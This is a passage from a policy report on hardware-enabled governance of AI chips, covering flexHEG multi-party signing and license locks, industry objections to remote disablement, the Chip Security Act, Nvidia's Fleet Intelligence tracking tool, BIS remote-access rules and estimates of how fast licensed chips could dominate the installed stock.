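Aarne and Petrie propose that a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, should all have to sign each new version of flexHEG's rules. Smaller states could share a key. Each version would expire after a set time, perhaps one month at first and later three, and a chip that hadn't received a newer version by then would lock down. If the approvers couldn't agree on a new version, a majority of them could extend the current one.

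Requiring all approvers to agree prevents a group of states from writing rules that slow down the chips or models on which a rival depends. But it also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be. Making updates voluntary could also protect chip owners, because they would install only versions that gave them more freedom, but they could then refuse security repairs too.

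Deciding how many signatures an extension needs involves the same trade-off as it does for a license. If one signature were enough, a state could approve strict new rules and then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centers. If two of the three approvers had to sign, two could refuse together and make demands of the third. But their own chips would lock down too, so the threat would be convincing mainly if they had found a way around the lock or could manage without their chips for longer than the third could.

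Chips could reveal a secret extension by attesting to their firmware version, but a state could claim that those chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

Security repairs are the hardest case. A state that discovers a flaw that frees its chips from the rules could refuse to sign the repair and remain the only state the rules don't bind. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this possibility alone could make binding rules unacceptable to major states. Repairs could perhaps require fewer signatures, since flexHEG can set a different threshold for each type of update. But a chip can't check whether new code only fixes a flaw or also changes a rule. Updates can also change the list of approvers, so any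 group large enough to pass such an update could remove a rival from the list.

Rival blocs that distrust each other's hardware could each build a guarantee processor. Every chip would have both processors attached and would lock down if their outputs didn't match, which is in effect a 2-of-2 rule. A backdoor in one bloc's processor couldn't unlock a chip by itself, but it could lock one by producing a wrong output.

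### Softening a lockout

A grace period would let a chip keep running after its license expired. But the chip can't distinguish an outage from a refusal, so a 30-day grace period would let the owner of the 100,000-chip cluster perform another 10^26 FLOP after a refusal, just as a license 30 days longer would. The chip could burn a fuse to prevent a second grace period, but a violator may need only one, and an honest owner would have no protection in a second outage.

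A violator would gain less if expired chips ran at reduced speed. At 10 percent speed, the same cluster would perform about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days and take 289 days to reach 10^26. A limit of 1 percent would slow a violator much more, but a hospital that normally needed one chip would need 100.

FlexHEG's alternative is a baseline ruleset, which sets a minimum of permitted work that nobody can revoke. It might allow anything on small clusters with slow outside connections, as well as particular models that authorities had approved as safe. The hospital could then carry on at full speed. However, a violator could try to link many small clusters with methods such as DiLoCo, and an approved model might later turn out to be dangerous. Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could repair a security flaw in the baseline without the owners' cooperation, and they expect a baseline to be too difficult for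 early versions of flexHEG anyway.

Emergency licenses would help in a political dispute only if they came from a body other than the issuer, such as a court or a neutral government. In the firmware design, the issuer could sign them in advance and leave them with that body. Petrie's security blocks generate a new random number for each request, so the issuer couldn't sign licenses in advance and the emergency body would need its own signing key. A thief could then steal a key from either body, and an owner whom the issuer had refused for good reason could try to persuade the other body to help. Requiring two of three judges to sign would make a wrong approval less likely, but lawful owners would wait longer for help.

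## Why do chip makers and buyers object to remote disablement?

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, says its products should never contain a kill switch, and China's government has accused the company of already including one. But much of the industry's lobbying concerns a milder measure, location verification. The US Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require chip makers to track where exported chips are, but not to be able to switch them off. Some arguments against location verification don't apply to operating licenses, while others apply even more strongly.

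### Is a lock a weakness in every chip?

The best-known statement of the security objection is Nvidia's August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes the post to David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. Reber argues that good security comes from layers of safeguards, so that no single failure can shut a system down. A built-in off switch would create a single point of failure that attackers would look for. He lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the systems that use Nvidia GPUs.

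Reber cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993, as a precedent. Officials kept copies of the chip's keys, an arrangement called key escrow, so that the government could read encrypted messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Reber adds that the mere existence of a government backdoor made users trust such systems less.

The best reply is that an operating license differs from the backdoors Reber criticizes, which could "remotely disable GPUs without user knowledge and consent". Under a licensing scheme, the owner knows about the lock, asks for each license and can bring it into the building on a drive. Nobody can use the license to log in to the chip or read its data. A thief with the issuer's key could mainly run chips without permission, whereas a stolen Clipper key could expose private messages. The proposals cover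 data center AI chips, so a scanner or a car with its own GPU would keep working.

Reber distinguishes optional software, which the user controls, from a hardwired switch, but Nvidia's own limit on cryptocurrency mining was not optional.

This reply answers only part of the objection. An owner who knows about the lock hasn't freely consented to it if every comparable chip has one. The license issuer is also a single point of failure, since a long enough attack on its servers would stop every chip that depended on them.

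The code that checks licenses could have bugs. Critics already raise a similar concern about location verification. Shao (2026) criticizes the Chip Security Act on cybersecurity grounds in *Chip Wall*, and Mark Dalton's commentary on the bill for the R Street Institute, *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), is subtitled "Building an Attack Surface". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that a software update could add location checks to existing systems without creating new hardware weaknesses. That reply is less reassuring for licensing, because a bug in the licensing code could let an attacker stop the chip, while a bug in location software might reveal or falsify its position.

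### What did China allege about the H20?

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip intended for the Chinese market. In a notice translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator referred to "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents (China Daily, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025).

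The regulator didn't name the experts or describe any test of an H20. Its claim may have come from the debate in Washington. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, thought the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products. Foster also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. CNAS and Petrie had argued that existing chips contain many of the parts needed for a license lock. But secure boot and attestation are not a remote off switch, and as of December 2026 there was no public evidence that the H20 has one. Nvidia's denial is hard for outsiders to check because much of its firmware is proprietary.

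The dispute suggests how a foreign buyer might react to a real lock. A country that relies on American chips already risks losing access to new ones. If the United States controlled the licenses, it could also disable chips the country had already bought. With seven-day licenses, the United States could shut down the country's data centers within about a week by refusing renewals during a trade dispute.

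Supporters of licensing can answer that a chip with an openly documented lock is easier to trust than one whose maker denies having a lock. Engineers from the buyer's country could examine the design, and its government could hold one of the signing keys. Buyers might also have to accept the lock to get the chips at all, as when BIS offered to exempt chips with suitable hardware from export controls. This could persuade a buyer with no other supply, but it wouldn't remove the fear of a second, hidden lock.

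### Would buyers choose other chips?

If buyers lose trust in American chips and switch to Huawei's, American companies could lose sales and the US government could lose influence, because an American issuer can't withhold licenses from Huawei's chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes Nvidia's worries about both backdoors and tracking to the risk that distrustful overseas customers could reduce its market share. DQIndia's commentary *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but objects to a government mandate because it would give the impression of deeper US control over American AI products.

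Nvidia's sales in China have collapsed. Reuters reports that the company made $17 billion there in the year to January 2025, or 13 percent of its revenue. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that by August 2026, Nvidia was describing its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centers as near zero. The first figure covers everything Nvidia sold in China, so the two aren't directly comparable.

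This is weak evidence of how buyers would respond to a license lock, because the chips didn't have one. The US government had banned sales of the better chips. China was also discouraging companies from buying American ones, to help domestic makers such as Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The H20 dispute may have contributed, but the sales figures can't show how much.

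Smuggling suggests that many Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips despite official suspicion of them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, an Israeli security firm reported in October 2026, more than a year after the H20 summons, that it had found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips on the company's network. The firm couldn't tell where the chips physically were. But these buyers were getting unlocked chips, and they might pay much less for chips that Washington could disable.

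Six companies wrote to congressional leaders that the Chip Security Act would bring more sales, faster export approvals and access to new markets, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. This too is a prediction, and it concerns location checks rather than license locks. There appears to be no published survey on whether buyers would accept a license lock, or at what discount. The contrast between Intel's paid activation and IBM's mainframe licensing suggests that buyers' acceptance would depend largely on what they got in return.

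A rough calculation shows which risk would matter most to a buyer. At $2 an hour, a chip earns $87,600 in five years. A three-day outage during that time would cost its owner $144. If the buyer saw a 5 percent chance that a government would permanently disable the chip halfway through those five years, the expected loss would be

0.05 × $43,800 = $2,190.

That is about 15 times the cost of the outage. A more reliable renewal service would therefore do little to reassure a buyer who mainly fears a political decision.

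### Is it feasible, and what would it cost?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the industry's main US trade group, opposed the Chip Security Act. Its president, John Neuffer, said in *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that members could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips, and warned that rushing such features into law could undermine trust in American technology. In a joint letter, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and other trade associations urged lawmakers to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology and industry engineers evaluate the options first. That request is sensible because the requirement would apply to a whole industry's products.

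Nvidia may have been more optimistic in private. Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that company representatives had said in technical discussions that they could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that by Foster's account they never put this in writing. It also reports that Nvidia did not confirm the claim or respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's word. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says that prototypes already run on H100s.

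Nvidia's own conduct suggests that location verification is feasible, at least for customers who cooperate. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying where chips are. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites a TechCrunch report that the tool can't identify smuggled chips by itself.

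The cost of locating chips also looks modest. The bill would accept site inspections, sworn statements from companies or a signal from the chip. In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found the signal to be the cheapest of these, according to Infobae's account of *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, cited in Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software system that times chips' responses would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Nvidia doesn't charge customers for Fleet Intelligence (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

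These findings don't show that disabling chips would be feasible or cheap. A location check can run as ordinary software and is still useful if it sometimes fails, because an inspector can follow up on a missing answer, whereas a license lock has to resist tampering by the owner and almost never stop a lawful chip. If 100,000 chips stopped by mistake for one day, owners would lose $4.8 million, nearly five times the institute's upper estimate for the cost of years of location checks. CSET estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually good enough to choose which sites to inspect, but an issuer who refused licenses based on these readings alone could shut down a lawful data center near a border.

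Nvidia has also argued that chip smuggling is too small a problem to matter. In October 2026, a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of controlled products, "a drop in the bucket" beside the computing power China already has. The spokesperson also said that tens of millions of GPUs were in service in approved countries. Half of one percent of 20 million is 100,000 chips, as many as in a leading developer's cluster, although not all of those GPUs would be top models. Court cases also cover only the smuggling that investigators have discovered. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

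### Who controls a chip after the sale?

Reber compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving. Better security wouldn't answer this objection, because someone who pays full price for a machine normally expects to decide how to use it, and a licensed chip would be worth little if the license issuer stopped cooperating.

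A chip lock would let a government enforce a restriction before a court had reviewed it. The owner might then have to go to court to get the chips restarted, and would lose income until the court ruled. Driving laws also restrict how people use their property, but a car still starts if its owner's license has expired, and the state has to catch and prosecute the driver.

Legal safeguards could partly answer this objection. A law could require the issuer to give reasons and advance notice, and to keep renewing licenses until a court had heard the owner's appeal. This principle has some support in Congress. According to CSIS, a draft of the Chip Security Act would prohibit any feature that could disable a chip without due process. But an issuer that had to wait for a hearing couldn't use the lock in an emergency. If the law made an exception for emergencies, owners would have to trust the government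 not to declare one too readily.

A government could also use the power to refuse licenses to punish critics. It could delay renewals for a university whose research embarrassed it, or for a company that hosted an opposition newspaper, and blame a technical problem. Publishing the rules for approval and reporting every refusal would make such abuse harder to hide. Hiding it would be harder still if the issuer had to renew licenses automatically unless an owner had broken one of a short list of rules.

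A plain license threatens privacy less than tracking does. The issuer would learn how many chips each owner had and roughly how heavily the owner used them, but not what the chips were computing. A location check would also reveal where the chips are, and monitoring software may collect more. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as an open-source program that reads data from the servers and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. But according to the TechCrunch report, the tool doesn't provide data directly to Nvidia. Customers would need to know who can see the data, especially now that Nvidia is making the tool compulsory for some of them.

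Buyers also care about resale value. Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026 that five-year-old servers with Nvidia's A100 chips had tripled in price and could cost up to $82,000. If those chips had needed licenses, their value would have depended on whether the issuer would keep licensing old models and approve new owners. The issuer could promise support for a fixed number of years, but a company could not run its chips for longer on its own.

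## What have laws and manufacturers adopted so far?

As of early December 2026, no known law requires an AI chip to check an operating license before it works, and no manufacturer is known to sell a data center AI chip with such a check. Governments and chip makers have concentrated on where chips are and who uses them. Nvidia has slowed some chips, or the links between them, to satisfy export rules, but no measure in force caps the size of a training run.

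### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the US bill that comes closest to regulating the chips themselves. Republican congressman Bill Huizenga introduced it with Bill Foster and six other members on May 15, 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby, *Chip Security Act*).

Ten days before the bill was introduced, Foster described a broader plan in which the Commerce Department would write two rules within six months (Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, 2025). One would track exported chips, and the other would keep a chip from starting up if it was not properly licensed under export controls. Foster accepted that the technology for the second would be harder to build, but thought it was time to begin discussing both. As introduced, the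 bill covered only tracking, requiring chip makers to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025).

Later drafts loosened that requirement too. The committee's version accepts any "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism" and lists periodic on-site audits as an example (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) also mentions location trackers and legal attestations (formal statements by a company, not reports signed by a chip). The Commerce Department would choose among these mechanisms, so an exporter might comply without changing the chip.

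Rehman points out that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, and that an owner with enough notice could hide the evidence. The smuggler in Malaysia did something similar when he installed 2,400 chips just long enough to satisfy inspectors.

H.R. 3447 identifies the chips it covers by their export control classification numbers (PolicySoup, *H.R. 3447 (119th) Bill Overview*). It applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers the chips within a foreign country, so it wouldn't affect chips that an American developer buys and uses in the United States.

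The committee also gave the Commerce Department more time, as Rehman's comparison shows:

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Set up reporting of suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Finish a study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
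| Require the stronger mechanisms, if the study supports them | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the study |

If the bill became law in December 2026, the deadline would be December 2027 for the basic requirement and December 2030 for any stronger one, though the department could act sooner.

Under the bill's reporting rule, if a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, the exporter gets a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism and then has to tell BIS. The chip keeps working throughout, which makes the bill very different from a licensing scheme. Under such a scheme, a chip that failed to renew its license would stop even if nobody investigated.

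The budget office expects the work to require the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at BIS and cost $12 million through 2031. That amount would pay for writing rules and processing export applications, but hardly for a service that signed new licenses for every exported chip each week.

### Is it law yet?

The bill had not become law as of December 4. Supporters are trying to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. By early November, the Senate's version included it, along with two other measures on chip exports and chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

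On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three chip bills in the final defense package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this his first signal of support. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg's Eastland that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that the bills had changed very little. The negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to vote on it.

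The bill's chances look good, since Congress has passed a defense package every year for half a century. But a year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the package. The final text could also differ from the committee's version in important details, such as the deadlines or the study of stronger mechanisms.

### What can Fleet Intelligence do?

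Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, is already in use. An agent, a program that customers install on their servers, collects readings such as power use, temperature and traffic between chips. An online service then shows customers which chips they have, where the chips are and how busy they are. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in.

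On newer chips, the tool also uses attestation, which lets the service check that a GPU is running approved firmware by comparing the GPU's report with Nvidia's reference records. According to Converge Digest, the tool supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but attestation works only on the last two. For Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, an auditor who relied on the tool would have to trust readings collected by software on the owner's servers.

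Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can't switch a chip off. Nvidia's announcement says that it "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations", and the company's technical post of May 2026 describes the agent as read-only. The documentation published with the software, Nvidia's *fleet intelligence agent*, also states "no system modifications". Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concludes that Nvidia might see its chips in a forbidden region but would have no technical way to deactivate them. Outsiders can read the published code to check what the agent does, but the code reveals nothing about the firmware inside the chip.

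The tool can also write its readings to local files instead of sending them over a network, which could help isolated data centers. But the files are in ordinary spreadsheet and text formats that an owner could edit, so an auditor would need some other protection against tampering.

Some of these readings resemble the ones Rahman and Tajdari used to detect hidden training jobs, so Fleet Intelligence might provide evidence about how customers use their chips as well as where they keep them. However, Nvidia presents it as a tool for maintenance and efficiency, and Rahman and Tajdari's results assumed that the owner couldn't alter the readings.

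The tool was optional when Nvidia introduced it in 2025, and Jacobs objected that smugglers could decline to install it. The requirement that Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 makes it mandatory only for neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, reports that the records will support BIS audits and that Nvidia will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia did not give a start date or explain how auditors would verify locations.

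Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers about 100,000 GPUs, which is probably a small fraction of the tens of millions in service in approved countries. The new requirement should increase that share, but it doesn't apply to American cloud companies or to foreign firms that run chips only for themselves.

Nvidia also uses future sales to influence how customers use its chips. It has indicated that it won't sell to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report summarized by Mint. A cloud company that broke this condition could lose its next order, but the chips it already had would keep running.

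### Controlling who rents the chips

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without importing them by renting time on chips in another country. The Commerce Department addressed this with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires an export license for advanced chips going to any data center that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, remote access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also applies to chips already installed abroad, so a data center that later starts providing this much access needs permission even though the chips haven't moved.

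TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

At the useful speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is low compared with a frontier training cluster. But it limits the computing power available at any one time, not the total computation used to train a model. BIS can also license larger amounts case by case.

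A company can't avoid the rule just by splitting its work between buildings, because the threshold also applies to "linked data centers", separate sites connected so that they operate as one pool (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Two sites that trained one model with DiLoCo would probably qualify, even if they exchanged data only occasionally. A customer could also rent from two unrelated cloud companies, which might not know about each other's involvement.

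The rule relies on record-keeping and requires exporters to find out how a foreign data center checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the restricted use. Exporters who ship without a license under certain provisions must also warn the buyer that a later change of use may need approval. Data centers that already provided this much access have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue, according to The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

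The government can already restrict how foreign owners use certain chips after a sale, but to enforce those restrictions it has to discover a violation and then punish the company. The chips do not measure how much computing power a Chinese customer is renting.

An earlier US proposal came closer to a technical limit on scale. In March 2026, Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, citing Reuters, described a draft rule under which orders of fewer than 1,000 chips could need an export license unless the manufacturer monitored the chips' use and disabled clustering. This resembles the fixed sets RAND proposed, with easier export as the incentive. Holland & Knight doesn't list any such condition among the main changes in the November rule.

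### What licensing would still need

Location verification supplies some of the information that a license issuer would want, but most of the lock is missing.

| Part of the scheme | What exists | What someone would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and firmware | Attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips | Attestation for older chips, and protection against an owner who extracts a chip's private key |
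| License check | None; a chip works whether or not the agent is installed | A check in the firmware or circuits that the owner can't remove |
| Meter | Readings collected on the owner's servers | A protected allowance that falls as the chip works |
| Response to a failed check | A report to the government, if the Chip Security Act passes | A halt or slowdown |
| Issuer | BIS, which approves exports | A body with a signing key, legal power to refuse renewals and a process for appeals |
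| Coverage | Exported chips and foreign cloud companies | Chips used in the United States, if the aim is to limit frontier training |
| Limit on scale | A legal threshold for remote access | Restricted links, or a count that follows each model |

The Chip Security Act might allow some of these parts to be added to exported chips. The study it calls for on stronger mechanisms could cover a license lock, and the Commerce Department could then require any mechanisms it found appropriate. If the final text kept the due-process condition that CSIS found in an earlier draft, the department would need an appeals process before it could use a lock. Domestic chips would need a separate law, because the bill covers only chips sent or transferred abroad.

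Foster intends to propose a stricter bill in 2027. According to Infobae's summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review, the bill would require licenses to operate advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its license before connecting. That would revive the part of his 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out. It is unclear whether "connecting" means starting up, going online or joining other chips. If chips needed a license only to join others, an unlicensed chip could still do small jobs alone.

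The bill may have a better chance in the new Congress. Foster is a Democrat, and his party won majorities in both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The scandal over reported links between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese spy has also increased support for chip controls in both parties. But that support is for bills that would block sales or track chips, and Congress has not voted on giving anyone the power to stop a chip from working after its sale.

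## How soon could licensed chips make up most of the stock?

If every maker put a license check in every new AI chip from today, licensed chips would provide more than half of the world's AI computing power in about nine months, because the industry is growing so fast. Developing the check and getting it into production would first take one to four years, according to published estimates, and no chip maker is known to have started.

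### The published timelines

Petrie's estimate of a year for a firmware lock was a best case. In the same 2024 paper, he expected a more robust lock in new hardware to take two to four years, a figure he took from CNAS. In the first flexHEG report, Petrie and colleagues wrote only that research and development would probably take several years. Petrie and Aarne gave more detailed figures in April 2025.

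| Plan | Estimate | Main assumption | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware lock (2024) | 12 months | Best case, with the manufacturer's help | The year ended in 2025 with no known release |
| Lock in new hardware (2024) | 2 to 4 years | Makers build it into new chips | Due between 2026 and 2028; only paper designs are public |
| FlexHEG added to existing hardware (2025) | 2 to 4 years | A well-funded team finds it easy to integrate | Due between 2027 and 2029 |
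| FlexHEG chips displace older ones in frontier development (2025) | 3.7 to 7.9 years | The count starts when the manufacturer begins work | No known start |

Petrie's firmware date has passed, but no manufacturer is known to have tried to develop the firmware, so the missed date doesn't show that he misjudged the engineering. His twelve months would start when a manufacturer agreed, and would have to include thorough testing. Petrie wants outside experts to attack the firmware before its release, because a manufacturer might care more about keeping costs and disruptions low than about security.

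Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. Companies were planning huge data centers for 2025 to 2030, and developers might keep using the same machines afterward. But 2027 was ambitious by their own estimates, since even the fastest schedule ran until April of that year.

One estimate divides the development work into four projects. A tamper-evident enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years, and the guarantee processor 12 to 44. The system for declaring and checking a chip's computations would take about 24. Software to test those records against a rule would take 4 person-years for simple rules and at least 10 more for complicated ones. The total is between 42 and 92 person-years, so a team of 30 could finish in about three years if it could do most of the work in parallel. That schedule may be optimistic, because each project depends on the ones before it.

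The known results so far are much more modest: a prototype that measures power use and a cheap demonstration unit.

If flexHEG proves hard to add to existing machines, it will have to be built into new chips. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, but they cite reports that a major change takes three years to reach the market.

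### Adding the lock to chips already sold

A firmware lock could cover chips already in data centers if their owners installed it, raised the rollback counter and proved both steps through attestation. The chip's signed report would have to include the counter's value, because the current firmware version doesn't show whether older versions can still load. Petrie isn't sure that existing reports include this value, but hopes manufacturers could add it. New chips are simpler, since the manufacturer can install the firmware and set the counter before selling them.

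An unwilling owner can decline the update. The old firmware has a genuine signature and the counter still allows it, so the chip keeps working without any contact with the manufacturer. The need for a new license can force the owner to accept updates after the lock is in place, but not the update that installs it, because a chip with the old firmware doesn't need a license.

Petrie proposes that governments require the update by law where they can. Where they can't, he suggests making it a condition of the warranty, or of the "presumption of approval" that makes it easier for some buyers to get export licenses for future chips. A cloud company that buys every new generation would probably comply. But a smuggler has no warranty to lose, and an owner who already has enough chips may not care about buying more.

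Fairly few owners would need to be persuaded. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If all five updated every chip they owned, 29 percent would remain unlicensed. In practice the unlicensed share would be higher, because some older chips may lack the spare fuses or the attestation that the firmware design needs.

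Owners could also add hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a server's network card or plugging a monitoring device into a spare slot. Each tray in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, for example, has eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be empty. A device in one of these slots might be able to read the AI chip's memory, but Nvidia's confidential mode currently blocks other companies' devices from doing so, and a skilled owner might falsify the readings. The owner could also unplug the device, so this approach needs a sealed enclosure or regular inspections.

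### How fast would new chips outweigh old ones?

If every new chip is licensed from a certain date and no old chip gets the lock, the unlicensed share of total computing power is

unlicensed share = (1/2)^(months since that date ÷ doubling time in months).

Petrie and Aarne cite an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If the world total grew at that rate, it would double three times in thirty months, and the chips in use at the start would make up one eighth of it. Their true share would be slightly lower, because some would have broken or gone out of use.

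The latest estimate is a little faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page that lists the institute's recent findings, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. This measures sales, but if sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total stock grows at the same rate. With nine months in the formula, the unlicensed share after thirty months is

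(1/2)^(30 ÷ 9) ≈ 0.099, or about one tenth.

Growth could easily slow. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they aren't statistically significant. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the trend can be relied on after 2030, when AI chips would start to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity. The table shows how much the growth rate matters. Its first row reflects an older estimate from Epoch AI that total computing power had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022.

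| Growth in total computing power | Unlicensed share after 30 months | Time until 90 percent is licensed |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 5% | 23 months |
| Doubles every 9 months | 10% | 30 months |
| Doubles every 10 months | 12.5% | 33 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 18% | 40 months |
| Doubles every 18 months | 31% | 5 years |
| Doubles every 24 months | 42% | 6.6 years |
| Sales stay level | 30% | Nearly 10 years |

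The last row assumes that sales double every nine months until the switch and then stay flat. At the switch, the existing stock equals about 13 months of sales. Licensed chips would therefore make up half of the total after 13 months, but the old chips would take 117 months to fall to a tenth of it, unless their owners retired them sooner.

Petrie and Aarne allow 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation's launch for the previous one to stop being useful in frontier development. If the total stock doubles every nine months, old chips would make up 8 percent of it after 2.7 years and 3 percent after 3.9 years. Waiting for the old chips to stop being useful is therefore a much stricter test than waiting for licensed chips to reach a simple majority.

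If all the major chipmakers began work in January 2027 and took one to four years to change their designs, licensed chips would pass 50% of total computing power between about October 2028 and October 2031. They would pass 90% between mid-2030 and mid-2033.

Even these dates assume that makers switch all their production at once. Epoch AI's sales estimates suggest that Nvidia switched from the A100 to the H100 gradually. Nvidia sold about 6,000 H100s and 215,000 A100s in the third quarter of 2022. The H100 didn't overtake the A100 in units until the second quarter of 2023, and Nvidia still sold about 15,000 A100s at the end of that year. A lock introduced only with a new generation could therefore take another year to reach nearly all new chips. Firmware could avoid some of this delay, because the manufacturer could install it on older models still in production.

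### Old chips keep their computing power

Old chips would make up a shrinking share of the total only because the total was growing, and they would still do as much work as before. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the computing power that makers had delivered so far at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. If licensing had begun then, the unlicensed share would have fallen to about a tenth in thirty months, but all of those older chips could still have been running.

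If sales kept doubling every nine months, starting licensing 27 months later would raise the unlicensed stock eightfold, to 120 million H100-equivalents. The percentages in the table would stay the same, because the table measures time from the day licensing begins.

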